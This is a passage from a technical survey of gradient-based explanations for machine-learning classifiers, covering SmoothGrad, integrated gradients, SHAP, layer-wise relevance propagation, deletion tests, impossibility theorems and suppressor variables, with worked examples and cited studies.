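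In the appendix to their 2010 paper, Baehrens and colleagues had proposed a similar average to counter outliers, taken over a hypercube around the input instead of over Gaussian noise. The average slope along an interval is the total change divided by the interval's length, so each entry of the averaged gradient is the difference between the average outputs on two opposite faces of the hypercube, divided by the distance between the faces. Each entry therefore measures the effect of a step of definite size, much like the finite changes that Scholbeck and colleagues recommend.

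Smilkov and colleagues chose σ by eye. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave a good balance between a clean map and a recognisable one, though the best level varied between images. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. This is unsurprising because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error left at 50 copies would take 200.

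Noise on this scale produces some impossible images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 falls below zero in 31% of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add further noise, and estimates its share at up to 12.6%. Averaging more copies will not remove this noise, because it comes from where the samples lie. NoiseGrad, a related approach described in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. This avoids impossible images but averages over different networks.

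### How much does averaging help?

The 2017 paper evaluated the maps mainly by eye. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared both methods numerically on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to each other). The test set had 565 photographs in which people had outlined the objects. SmoothGrad used 50 copies and noise of 20% of the pixel range. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

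| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution inside the object (higher is better) | 0.411 (0.389–0.432) | 0.517 (0.498–0.536) |
| Share of images whose top pixel is inside the object (higher is better) | 0.361 (0.322–0.402) | 0.706 (0.667–0.743) |
| Deletion test, first 5% of removals (lower is better) | 8.45 (8.33–8.56) | 8.10 (7.96–8.24) |
| Deletion test, first 20% of removals (lower is better) | 8.08 (7.94–8.22) | 7.02 (6.83–7.20) |
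| Average sensitivity of the map to small input changes (lower is better) | 0.922 (0.893–0.953) | 0.468 (0.451–0.485) |
| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 |

SmoothGrad scores best on every measure of quality, and none of the intervals overlap. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the output falls, so SmoothGrad's lower scores suggest that it ranks influential pixels better. These results are more informative than the localisation scores because the researchers had chosen SmoothGrad's settings for good localisation on 50 other photographs, while the plain gradient has no settings to tune. A network may also rely on the background, in which case a map that stays inside the object is wrong.

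The advantage in the deletion test is small for the first 5% of removals, and SmoothGrad takes about 56 times as long. Other methods did better. For example, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the score backwards through the layers, placed 0.644 of its attribution inside the object and took 0.08 seconds. The evidence suggests that averaging improves on the plain gradient for this network, but not that it is the best available method.

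### Changing the training instead

If noise comes from a jagged score function, one can also train a network with a smoother score. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training, which looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error and then trains the network to resist it. They also added a block that blurs the signals in an early layer, mixes them and adds the result back to the original signals. For a model with one unit, f(x) = H(w·x), they show that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most

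K × ‖w‖² × d,

where K is the largest curvature of H. This explains why a smoother function should have more stable maps. The bound does not cover the rectifier, however, because its slope jumps at zero and no finite K exists.

They trained ordinary, adversarial and blurred adversarial networks on three sets of images: clothing (FMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNette). Adversarial training concentrated the plain gradient on fewer pixels and made it more stable when they added noise to the image. But the gradient became less stable relative to changes in the network's scores. This relative instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for clothing, and blurring reduced it only to 11.77. For CIFAR-10, blurring barely changed it, from 2.55 to 2.54.

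Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether plain-gradient maps contained enough information to understand the network's decision. The maps were for 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10, and the students did not know which network had produced each map. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary network's maps, 2.99 for the adversarial network's and 3.33 for the blurred version's. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the blurred version's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's and 15% the ordinary network's.

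The students also rated how far each map made them trust the network's classification, and the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 in the same order. But the ordinary network was much more accurate, at 90.9% on CIFAR-10 against 80.8% for the blurred adversarial one, and the gap on FMNIST was similar. The students therefore placed more trust in networks that made about twice as many mistakes. Adversarially trained networks do resist deliberate manipulation far better, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure, but the students saw only the maps. The study did not test whether a clearer map helped them recognise a wrong decision.

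## Does the gradient say what produced the decision, or only what would change it?

When a model's predicted probability is very close to 0 or 1, its gradient can be almost zero even for the feature that decided the outcome. In the earlier example, the score is s = x₁² + x₂ − 1 and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At (3, 0.5) the score is 8.5, p exceeds 0.999 and the gradient of p is about (0.0012, 0.0002). The entry for x₁ is almost 400 times smaller than it was at (1, 0.5). Yet if x₁ were 0 instead of 3, p would be only 0.378 and the label would be negative.

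The gradient correctly shows that a small change in x₁ would leave p almost unchanged, because p is already close to its maximum. This is saturation, where the output is nearly flat around an input. A chemist can learn from such a short gradient that no small step will change the decision. But if she wants to know why p is so high, she could easily conclude that x₁ hardly matters.

In this example the logistic function causes all of the flattening, which shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. The gradient of the log-odds is (6, 1), which still ranks x₁ first. If the score itself is flat, as in the networks with capped outputs that Matuszek and colleagues built, the log-odds are flat too.

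At (0, 0.5), p is 0.378 and its gradient is (0, 0.235). The entry for x₁ is exactly zero, even though changing x₁ to either 2 or −2 would raise p to 0.97. Saturation is not the cause. As x₁ varies, p is lowest at x₁ = 0, so the slope there is zero however much p rises on either side. Using the log-odds doesn't help, because their gradient is (0, 1) and the entry for x₁ is still zero.

A gradient can also be zero because the output jumps between fixed values. The network in *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* learns whether a candidate solution satisfies the constraints of a linear program. The true answer jumps between yes and no, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The trained network's gradients still gave some useful information about how the inputs affected the answer, but only because the network approximates the jump with a continuous function.

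### Using the curvature

Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the zero gradient with three clusters of points in a horizontal row. The middle cluster has a different label from the outer two, so only the horizontal coordinate matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so the explanation vector there is zero.

Their remedy is to use second derivatives. For a short step ε from x₀,

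p(x₀ + ε) ≈ p(x₀) + ∇p·ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at x₀. If the gradient is zero, only the last term is left. Among steps of equal length, that term is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of p in that direction.

At (0, 0.5) the second derivative is 0.47 in x₁ and 0.058 in x₂, and the mixed derivative is zero. The leading eigenvector is therefore (1, 0), which correctly identifies x₁. For a step of 0.5 in x₁, the formula predicts that p rises by 0.059, and it actually rises by 0.060.

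The eigenvector gives an axis but not which way to move along it, because replacing ε with −ε leaves εᵀHε unchanged. In this example the direction doesn't matter, since x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2 give the same probability. But if the score were x₁² + x₁³ + x₂ − 1, the gradient and the Hessian at (0, 0.5) would be the same, while x₁ = 2 would give a probability of almost 1 and x₁ = −2 a probability of 0.011. A user who moved to x₁ = −2 would therefore raise the probability of the negative label.

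Baehrens and colleagues turn to the Hessian if the first derivative is zero, but at (0, 0.5) the gradient as a whole is not zero, because its x₂ entry is 0.235. Someone who followed this advice would stop at the gradient and report that x₁ has no influence. But changing x₁ by h adds h² to the score, while raising x₂ by h adds h, so x₂ matters more for steps shorter than 1 and x₁ for longer ones. It would be safer to check the curvature whenever any entry of the gradient is zero.

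The second-order term does not help where the classifier is flat, because the second derivatives there are also close to zero. At (3, 0.5) the second derivative in x₁ is only about −0.007. Even with the second-order term, the approximation predicts that p would fall by 0.035 if x₁ were lowered from 3 to 0, but the actual drop is 0.622. The term also does not help with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are flat almost everywhere. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They recommend wider Parzen windows and suggest future work on distances to the decision boundary and on the omission methods of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which they expect to need much more computation.

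### Dividing the output among the features

An attribution measures each feature's contribution by assigning it a share of the output, or of the difference between the output and the output at a reference input called the baseline. The gradient instead measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. An attribution is complete if its shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline.

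Gradient times input, the product of slope and feature value that Seitz found robust to differences in scale for linear models, is a simple attribution with a baseline of zero. It follows from the first-order approximation

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

in which each term of the sum becomes the attribution of one feature.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix saturation. Between (0, 0) and (3, 0.5), p rises by 0.731, but the attributions for p at (3, 0.5) are 0.0037 and 0.0001, which add up to about half a percent of that rise. For the score, which doesn't saturate, the attributions are 18 and 0.5, although the score rises by only 9.5. Their sum is too large because the curve keeps getting steeper, so its slope at the end is greater than its average slope.

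Integrated gradients, the method that Walter and colleagues tested on molecules, instead uses the average slope between the baseline and the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, f changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change f(x) − f(x′), and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the attributions.

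For the score at (3, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are exactly 9 and 0.5. For the probability, they are about 0.668 and 0.063. The line from the baseline to the input crosses the decision boundary about 31% of the way along, where p rises steeply. The flat region around the input contributes little to the average gradient, but the average includes this rise, which the gradient at the input misses.

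SHAP divides the same difference using Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over all orders, as Roth did for molecular fragments. Here each step switches one feature from its baseline value to its actual value. If x₁ comes first, it raises p by 0.731 and x₂ then adds almost nothing. If x₂ comes first, it raises p by 0.109 and x₁ then adds 0.622. The averages are 0.676 for x₁ and 0.054 for x₂.

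| Method (baseline (0, 0) where one applies) | x₁ and x₂ at (3, 0.5) | x₁ and x₂ at (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of p | 0.0012, 0.0002 | 0, 0.235 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0037, 0.0001 | 0, 0.118 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.668, 0.063 | 0, 0.109 |
| SHAP | 0.676, 0.054 | 0, 0.109 |
| Difference to be divided | 0.731 | 0.109 |

At (3, 0.5), integrated gradients and SHAP show that the large value of x₁ produced most of the probability, which the gradient could not show. At (0, 0.5), however, every method still assigns zero to x₁.

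### Choosing the baseline

That zero is correct for the baseline (0, 0), because x₁ has the same value there as in the input and so cannot account for any difference in p. With a baseline of (2, 0.5), integrated gradients gives x₁ an attribution of −0.593, so the low value of x₁ accounts for the entire drop in p from 0.971 to 0.378.

This comparison also shows that the plain gradient violates sensitivity, an axiom behind integrated gradients. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* summarises two axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method. One requires that two networks with equal outputs for every input get equal attributions. The other, sensitivity, requires a zero attribution for any feature the function doesn't depend on. It also requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and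 have different predictions. The inputs (0, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) differ only in x₁ and have very different probabilities, yet the gradient entry for x₁ at (0, 0.5) is zero.

Completeness can itself produce a misleading zero. With a baseline of (−3, 0.5), the input (3, 0.5) has the same probability as the baseline, so x₁ gets an attribution of zero. Along the line between them, the probability falls and then rises by the same amount, so the two contributions cancel.

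Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret an attribution. Common choices include all zeros, the average input, a sample of training cases and a blurred copy of an image. With standardised features, a zero baseline is the average input, so a feature with an average value gets no credit even if the model relies on it. The study of linear programs used a baseline of 0.1 for one group of inputs because zero would have lain exactly on the decision boundary, where gradients may be less reliable.

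An example from climate science makes the choice of baseline look less arbitrary. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network by Mamalakis and colleagues that estimates a year's average global temperature from a temperature map. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attributions for 2022 were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, they highlighted land and midlatitude oceans, which explains why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. With the map for 2025, they were small because they had to account for a difference of only 0.3°C. Each baseline is defensible, and users can choose between them if they know which comparison they want.

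But users often have no particular comparison in mind, so they use the program's default. The inputs between the baseline and the case may also be unrealistic. Integrated gradients uses mixtures of the two, while SHAP combines some features of the case with baseline values for the others, even if that combination could never occur. One can instead average over values of the missing features that are realistic given the features present. Sarpong and Commey point out that this changes the Shapley values unless the features are independent. It also requires a model of how the features depend on one another.

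### Passing the score back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, redistributes a network's score backwards by applying a rule at each layer. Let aⱼ be the output of unit j and wⱼₖ its weight in unit k of the next layer, so that unit j contributes zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to unit k. If Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, the basic rule gives unit j

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) × Rₖ,

where the sum over i includes the constant added in unit k. Each unit thus passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received on the forward pass.

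The two-unit network from the previous section had the score 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (2, 1) the score is 5, of which 3 comes from the first unit and 2 from the second. In the first unit, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1, and multiplying by the unit's weight of 3 gives 6 and −3. In the second unit, which has a weight of 1, x₁ contributes 2, x₂ contributes 1 and the constant contributes −1. In total, x₁ contributes 8, x₂ contributes −2 and the constant contributes −1, which add up to 5.

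The gradient at (2, 1) is (4, −2), so gradient times input also gives 8 and −2. The results match because LRP's basic rule reduces to gradient times input for networks of rectifiers. LRP therefore has the same implicit baseline of zero, and it differs from gradient times input only when one changes the rule.

A popular variant passes relevance back only along positive contributions. In the example, the first unit passes all of its 3 to x₁, and the second splits its 2 between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 2 to 1, for totals of 4.33 and 0.67. The attribution of x₂ changes from negative to positive, although setting x₂ to 0 would raise the score from 5 to 7. As Higgs and colleagues note, this rule can be informative when someone wants only the evidence for a class, but it is a bad choice for anyone who needs to know the evidence against it.

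*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME each approximate the model near an input with a simple function. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the approximation error. This helps explain why they can disagree about the same prediction without any of them being wrong. The gradient describes the smallest neighbourhood, while integrated gradients and SHAP depend on the model's outputs as far away as the baseline.

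### What a deletion test rewards

A deletion test, or pixel-flipping, removes features in ranked order and records how soon the prediction changes. An explanation scores well if removing its top few features changes the label. As in some of the earlier omission methods, "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another, so the result depends on the replacement.

The test measures contribution, and a correct gradient can fail it. At (0.9, 1.1) the example score is 0.91, so the label is positive. The gradient of the score is (1.8, 1), which ranks x₁ first because a small change in x₁ affects the score 1.8 times as much as an equal change in x₂. But replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the score to 0.1 and keeps the label positive, while replacing x₂ with 0 lowers it to −0.19 and flips the label. The test therefore favours ranking x₂ first, as integrated gradients does when it attributes 0.81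 of the score to x₁ and 1.1 to x₂.

In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025), Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues used a deletion test on support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, the two kinds of model that Baehrens and colleagues had explained with a Parzen surrogate. Bley and colleagues first rewrote each classifier as a neural network that gives every input the same label as the original.

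For a support vector machine with the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the network starts from pairs made up of one positive training point uᵢ and one negative training point uⱼ. Each pair has a linear unit,

zᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ)·(x − mᵢⱼ) + (1/γ) log(αᵢ/αⱼ),

where mᵢⱼ is the midpoint between the two points and αᵢ and αⱼ are the sizes of their weights. A smooth version of the maximum then combines the units over the positive points, and a smooth version of the minimum combines the results over the negative points.

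If the machine's constant b is zero, the new output simplifies to (1/γ) × log(P/N), where P is the weighted sum of the kernels on positive points and N is the same sum for negative points. The original score, P − N, has the same sign as the new output but goes to zero far from the data. Apart from the factor 1/γ, the new output is the log-odds of a Parzen surrogate that uses the machine's kernel and weights. The 2010 and 2025 proposals are therefore more similar than they appear, although the 2010 proposal needs only the classifier's labels, while the 2025 proposal needs access to its internals.

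The earlier one-dimensional machine had a negative point at 0 and a positive point at 2, and the gradient of its score pointed the wrong way at x = −2. Its rewritten output is 4(x − 1), which keeps the boundary at x = 1. The slope is now 4 everywhere, so the gradient never points the wrong way and the output doesn't saturate.

The nearest-neighbour classifier has an equally simple equivalent network. If k is 5, the majority label is that of the class whose third-nearest point is closer to x. The network computes the squared distance to the third-nearest negative point minus the squared distance to the third-nearest positive point, and this difference is positive exactly when the label is. Unlike the count of neighbours, it varies continuously with x.

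Bley and colleagues then apply LRP to these networks. The attributions depend on a reference point for each pair, which they place between the origin and the pair's midpoint, so this method also has a baseline. An explanation takes about as much computation as two predictions.

They compared the methods on 11 data sets. After each removal they recorded 1 if the label stayed the same and −1 if it flipped, then averaged these values, so lower scores are better. The table gives the results for support vector machines on five of the data sets.

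| Data set | Squared gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (medical images) | 0.704 | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| Catalyst | 0.606 | −0.043 | −0.047 | −0.040 | −0.116 |
| Real estate | 0.543 | 0.573 | 0.428 | 0.383 | 0.385 |
| Rice | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| Wine quality | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.355 | 0.326 | 0.277 |

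The squared gradient had the worst score on 9 of the 11 data sets and the best on one, Rice. On Rice, its lead over the next-best method was more than twice the reported standard deviation, so it is probably not due to chance. LRP came first or second on 8 data sets. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the gradient methods do not apply, LRP beat SHAP and single-feature removal on 9 of the 11 data sets.

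These results count against squared gradients as a measure of contribution, but they are weaker evidence against the explanation vector of 2010. Squaring discards the sign, so a feature that counts strongly against the predicted class ranks as high as one that counts for it, even though removing it makes the label more secure. Gradient times input uses the same gradients of the same models but keeps the sign, and it scored better than the squared gradient on 9 data sets. On BreastMNIST, the score was 0.704 for the squared gradient and 0.222 for gradient times input, where lower is better. Much of the poor result therefore comes from how Bley and colleagues used the gradient.

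They were also testing their own method. They chose its settings with a rule of thumb from their own experiments, but ran integrated gradients with only 10 steps and SHAP with only 10 random orders. Their comparison of gradient times input on the original machine and on the rewritten one is more convincing, because it isolates the effect of removing saturation and the wrong directions. The rewritten version scored better on every data set.

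In their study of white wines, a support vector machine predicted tasters' ratings, and a moderate amount of sugar contributed more to a high rating than either less or more sugar did. If sugar were the only feature, the gradient would be zero for a wine with the best amount. A winemaker would correctly learn from the gradient to leave the sugar alone, but not that the sugar was a reason for the high rating.

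### A test with known equations

For most models nobody knows the correct explanation, so when two methods disagree, one of them could be wrong. Higgs and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations from 1963 that describes a simplified convection current. They trained a neural network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, which is a regression task rather than classification. The forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

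Because the equations are known, the researchers could compute how the true forecast responds to a small change in the starting state. They built three references from these derivatives: the derivative itself, the derivative times the state, and the average of the derivatives along a path from the mean state. They compared these references with seven explanation methods at 500 states.

The methods formed three groups, each of which included one reference. The plain gradient was grouped with the true derivative. Gradient times input and three versions of LRP were grouped with the derivative times the state. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values were grouped with the path average. Correlations between the first two groups were close to zero, from −0.08 to 0.02, and rose to at most 0.35 when signs were ignored.

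The difference is clear in the middle of the system's butterfly-shaped pattern, where x and y are both near zero. A tiny change there determines which wing the state moves into, so the gradients for x and y are large. Gradient times input assigns both variables low scores because it multiplies these gradients by values close to zero. A forecaster deciding which variable to measure more precisely should use the gradient there.

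The study is good evidence that sensitivity and attribution are different quantities, and that one cannot judge a gradient by how well it matches an attribution. It doesn't show which is more useful, because each reference applies a method's own formula to the true derivatives, and a network that had learned those derivatives perfectly would match the reference by construction. Agreement within groups was also imperfect. Gradient times input correlated at 0.95 with two versions of LRP but at only 0.68 with the version that uses positive contributions alone.

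The explanations also tended to differ most from their references in the stable parts of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Small errors do not grow there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives. Its gradient still correctly describes how the network responds to small changes in its input, but the weather may respond differently.

### The impossibility theorem

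So far, attributions seem better for finding out what produced a decision. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case against relying on them. It proves that any complete and linear attribution method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model.

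Two models with a single feature show how this can happen. Suppose the input is x = 3 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs 0 until x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 1. Model B rises from 0 with a slope of 1 until x = 2 and then falls at the same rate. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution must be 1 in both cases. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

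Someone who sees only the attribution has to treat the two models alike. If they conclude that raising x raises the output, they are right about A and wrong about B. If they toss a coin, they are right half the time about each. By linearity, the argument extends to more features if we take a sum of such functions, one per feature.

The theorem also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour elsewhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes this as a moderate requirement that neural networks easily meet. The baseline must also be some distance from the input. If the baseline in the example were 2.9, the attribution would be 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, which would distinguish them.

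The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. At x = 3 it is 1 for A and −1 for B, which is the information that the attribution lacks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed for questions about a sufficiently small neighbourhood. This guarantee does not extend to larger neighbourhoods, as the valley at (0, 0.5) shows.

The theorem proves only that the attribution is uninformative for some models, and a particular trained network may not be one of them. At (3, 0.5) in the running example, integrated gradients gives x₁ a large positive attribution, and raising x₁ does raise p. But a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether it is informative for their own model.

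Another reply is to restrict the class of possible models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats an explanation as informative if learning it rules out enough of the functions that the model might be. SHAP values for d features give d equations in 2ᵈ − 1 unknowns, which are the model's average outputs for different sets of features. With 20 features, there are 20 equations and 1,048,575 unknowns. If the class is very rich, it contains functions that satisfy the equations and still fit almost any data, so the SHAP values reveal little. They can reveal a lot when the class is more restricted. For example, if the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's attribution by its difference from the baseline gives its weight exactly.

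The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input. A rich class therefore contains functions that agree with a given model almost everywhere but have any gradient one likes at the input. Replacing the model with one of these functions would not change the SHAP values much. So for rich models, we may be unable to infer anything about behaviour further away from the gradient, or about behaviour close by from the SHAP values.

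*VARSHAP* (2025) argues that two models can behave identically around an input and still get very different attributions from SHAP or integrated gradients because they differ elsewhere. It proposes a local attribution based on variance, which depends less on the model's behaviour far from the input. But negating the output leaves its variance unchanged, so the variance cannot show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction.

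The theorem most undermines the use of attributions to predict what a model would do if the input changed. In the example with models A and B, the attribution of 1 is correct for both, since moving from the baseline to the input raised each output by 1, but it is a mistake to read it as a slope. People who look at a ranked list of features rarely distinguish this total change from a slope. A bank customer who learns that income counted heavily against a loan will naturally assume that a slightly higher income would help.

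Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs, much as Scholbeck and colleagues advise for a planned step. For example, someone might want to know whether lowering x₁ by 2.5 from (3, 0.5) would change the label. Running the model at (0.5, 0.5) gives a probability of 0.438, so it would. The gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003, and the attribution describes a return to the baseline instead of a step of 2.5. Testing altered inputs takes much more computation when nobody knows which change to try, since raising, lowering or keeping each of 20 features gives about 3.5 billion combinations.

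## Do the highlighted features matter in the data, or only to the model?

A gradient can have a large entry for a feature unrelated to the class. Suppose the true class y is +1 or −1, and a sensor measures it with interference d, so that x₁ = y + d. The interference is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and independent of y. A second sensor picks up only the interference, so x₂ = d. A model with the score s = 4(x₁ − x₂) and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) always recovers the class, because x₁ − x₂ = y.

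At (1.5, 0.5), p is 0.982 and its gradient is (0.071, −0.071), so the two features rank equally. Yet x₂ alone cannot help predict the class, because it has the same distribution in positive and negative cases. It is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Using x₁ alone gives the right class in 84% of cases, and adding x₂ raises this to 100%.

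*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. A doctor who sees a large entry for age could wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease.

### Weights and patterns

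Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The weights of a linear model describe how to extract a signal from the measurements, which is different from where in the measurements the signal appears. To find out where it appears, they replace the weights w with

a = Cov(x) w,

which is the covariance of each feature with the model's output. They call a the activation pattern. In the example, the variance of x₁ is 2, the variance of x₂ is 1 and their covariance is 1. With w = (1, −1), the pattern is (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), so x₂ drops out.

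Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues extended the argument to methods designed for nonlinear models in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). They gave both features Gaussian noise with correlation c and derived what each method outputs for the best possible classifier. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, one of the settings they plot, the weights are 0.703 for x₁ and −0.711 for x₂. The gradient entry is therefore slightly larger in magnitude for x₂, even though x₂ is unrelated to the class. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients also give x₂ a nonzero attribution. The activation pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the training data give it zero.

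No method that uses only the model could make this distinction. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights would mean something different if the features were independent. The model would then be adding up separate pieces of evidence instead of cancelling noise.

A deletion test doesn't reveal the problem either. At (0.5, 1.5) the class is −1 and p is 0.018. Replacing x₂ with 0 raises p to 0.88 and flips the label, so x₂ counts as important under this test.

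### Experiments with known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested how often this happens, using artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected two patches on the left. Interference unrelated to the class affected the upper left patch and a patch in the upper right, so an explanation that highlighted the right side attributed importance to suppressors. The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

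At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, but most explanation methods still highlighted the upper right patch. Averaged over many images, LIME's maps separated relevant from irrelevant pixels with a median area under the curve of about 0.6, little better than chance. Methods based on activation patterns came close to 1. For single images, two methods that pass activation patterns back through a network did best, followed by the plain gradient.

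The success of these two methods is less impressive as local explanation. Wilming and colleagues observe that the methods' maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. This did not hurt the methods here because the correct explanation was the same for every image, but local explanations are meant to allow for differences between images.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to nonlinear problems. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy 64 by 64 pixel backgrounds and tested 16 explanation methods on three types of model. In one task, the shapes appeared in random positions and orientations. In another, called XOR, every image contained both shapes, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background). Smoothing the background noise made neighbouring pixels correlated,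 so background pixels could act as suppressors.

Explanations were usually worse with smoothed backgrounds. Suppressors are a likely cause, but they may not account for the whole drop, because the signal was also weaker in the smoothed images for every task except XOR. Methods based on activation patterns did very well on linear problems but not on most of the nonlinear ones.

With smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the explanation methods on the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. This result counts against the methods, but it also shows a limit of the benchmark. An edge detector never uses the model, so its output would be the same even if the model had learned nothing. The score therefore measures how well a map locates the shapes, which can differ from how well it explains the classifier.

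### A correction for nonlinear models

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the activation pattern to single decisions. Their example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, so x₃ is a suppressor. The ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and its gradient is

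(s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.5, the gradient is (−0.5, 1, 1.5), and the suppressor ranks first.

The PatternLocal method starts from a local linear fit, such as LIME's or the gradient itself. It then computes the covariance of each feature with the fit's output, giving more weight to training cases near the one being explained. In the example, using covariances from the whole data set gives (−0.5, 1, 0), so the suppressor's score is zero.

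The paper states that this works for any local weighting that depends only on distance, but the derivation uses the covariances of the whole data set. If d has variance 1 and the weights come from a Gaussian window of width 1, the result is proportional to (−0.125, 0.375, 0.25), and the suppressor ranks above x₁. As the window narrows, the features become nearly uncorrelated within it, and the result becomes parallel to the gradient again. The correction therefore loses its effect as the weighting becomes more local, because it depends on correlations that appear only over a wide region.

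Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the XOR and moving-shape tasks in the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, although edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the correct answers, which a user with real data would not have. PatternLocal also needs training cases that line up with one another, so it suits brain scans better than ordinary photographs.

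### Which question does each side answer?

The model's output does depend on x₂, and the gradient correctly measures that dependence. The table lists what is true of x₂ in the first example.

| Question about x₂ at (1.5, 0.5) | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone edits x₂ alone? | Yes, the slope is −0.071 |
| Would accuracy fall if the second sensor failed and always read 0? | Yes, from 100% to 84% |
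| Does x₂ differ between the two classes? | No |
| Does the output change if the interference itself grows? | No, because x₁ and x₂ rise together |
| Would changing x₂ change the true class? | No |

The gradient answers the question about editing x₂ alone, and the activation pattern answers the one about the classes. Both answers are right.

Haufe and colleagues define the "statistical association property", which a method has if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. They argue that a method needs this property to be useful for checking models, making scientific discoveries or choosing interventions. The argument is convincing for discoveries and interventions, since a biologist looking for causes of a disease, for example, has no use for a feature that only corrects a measurement.

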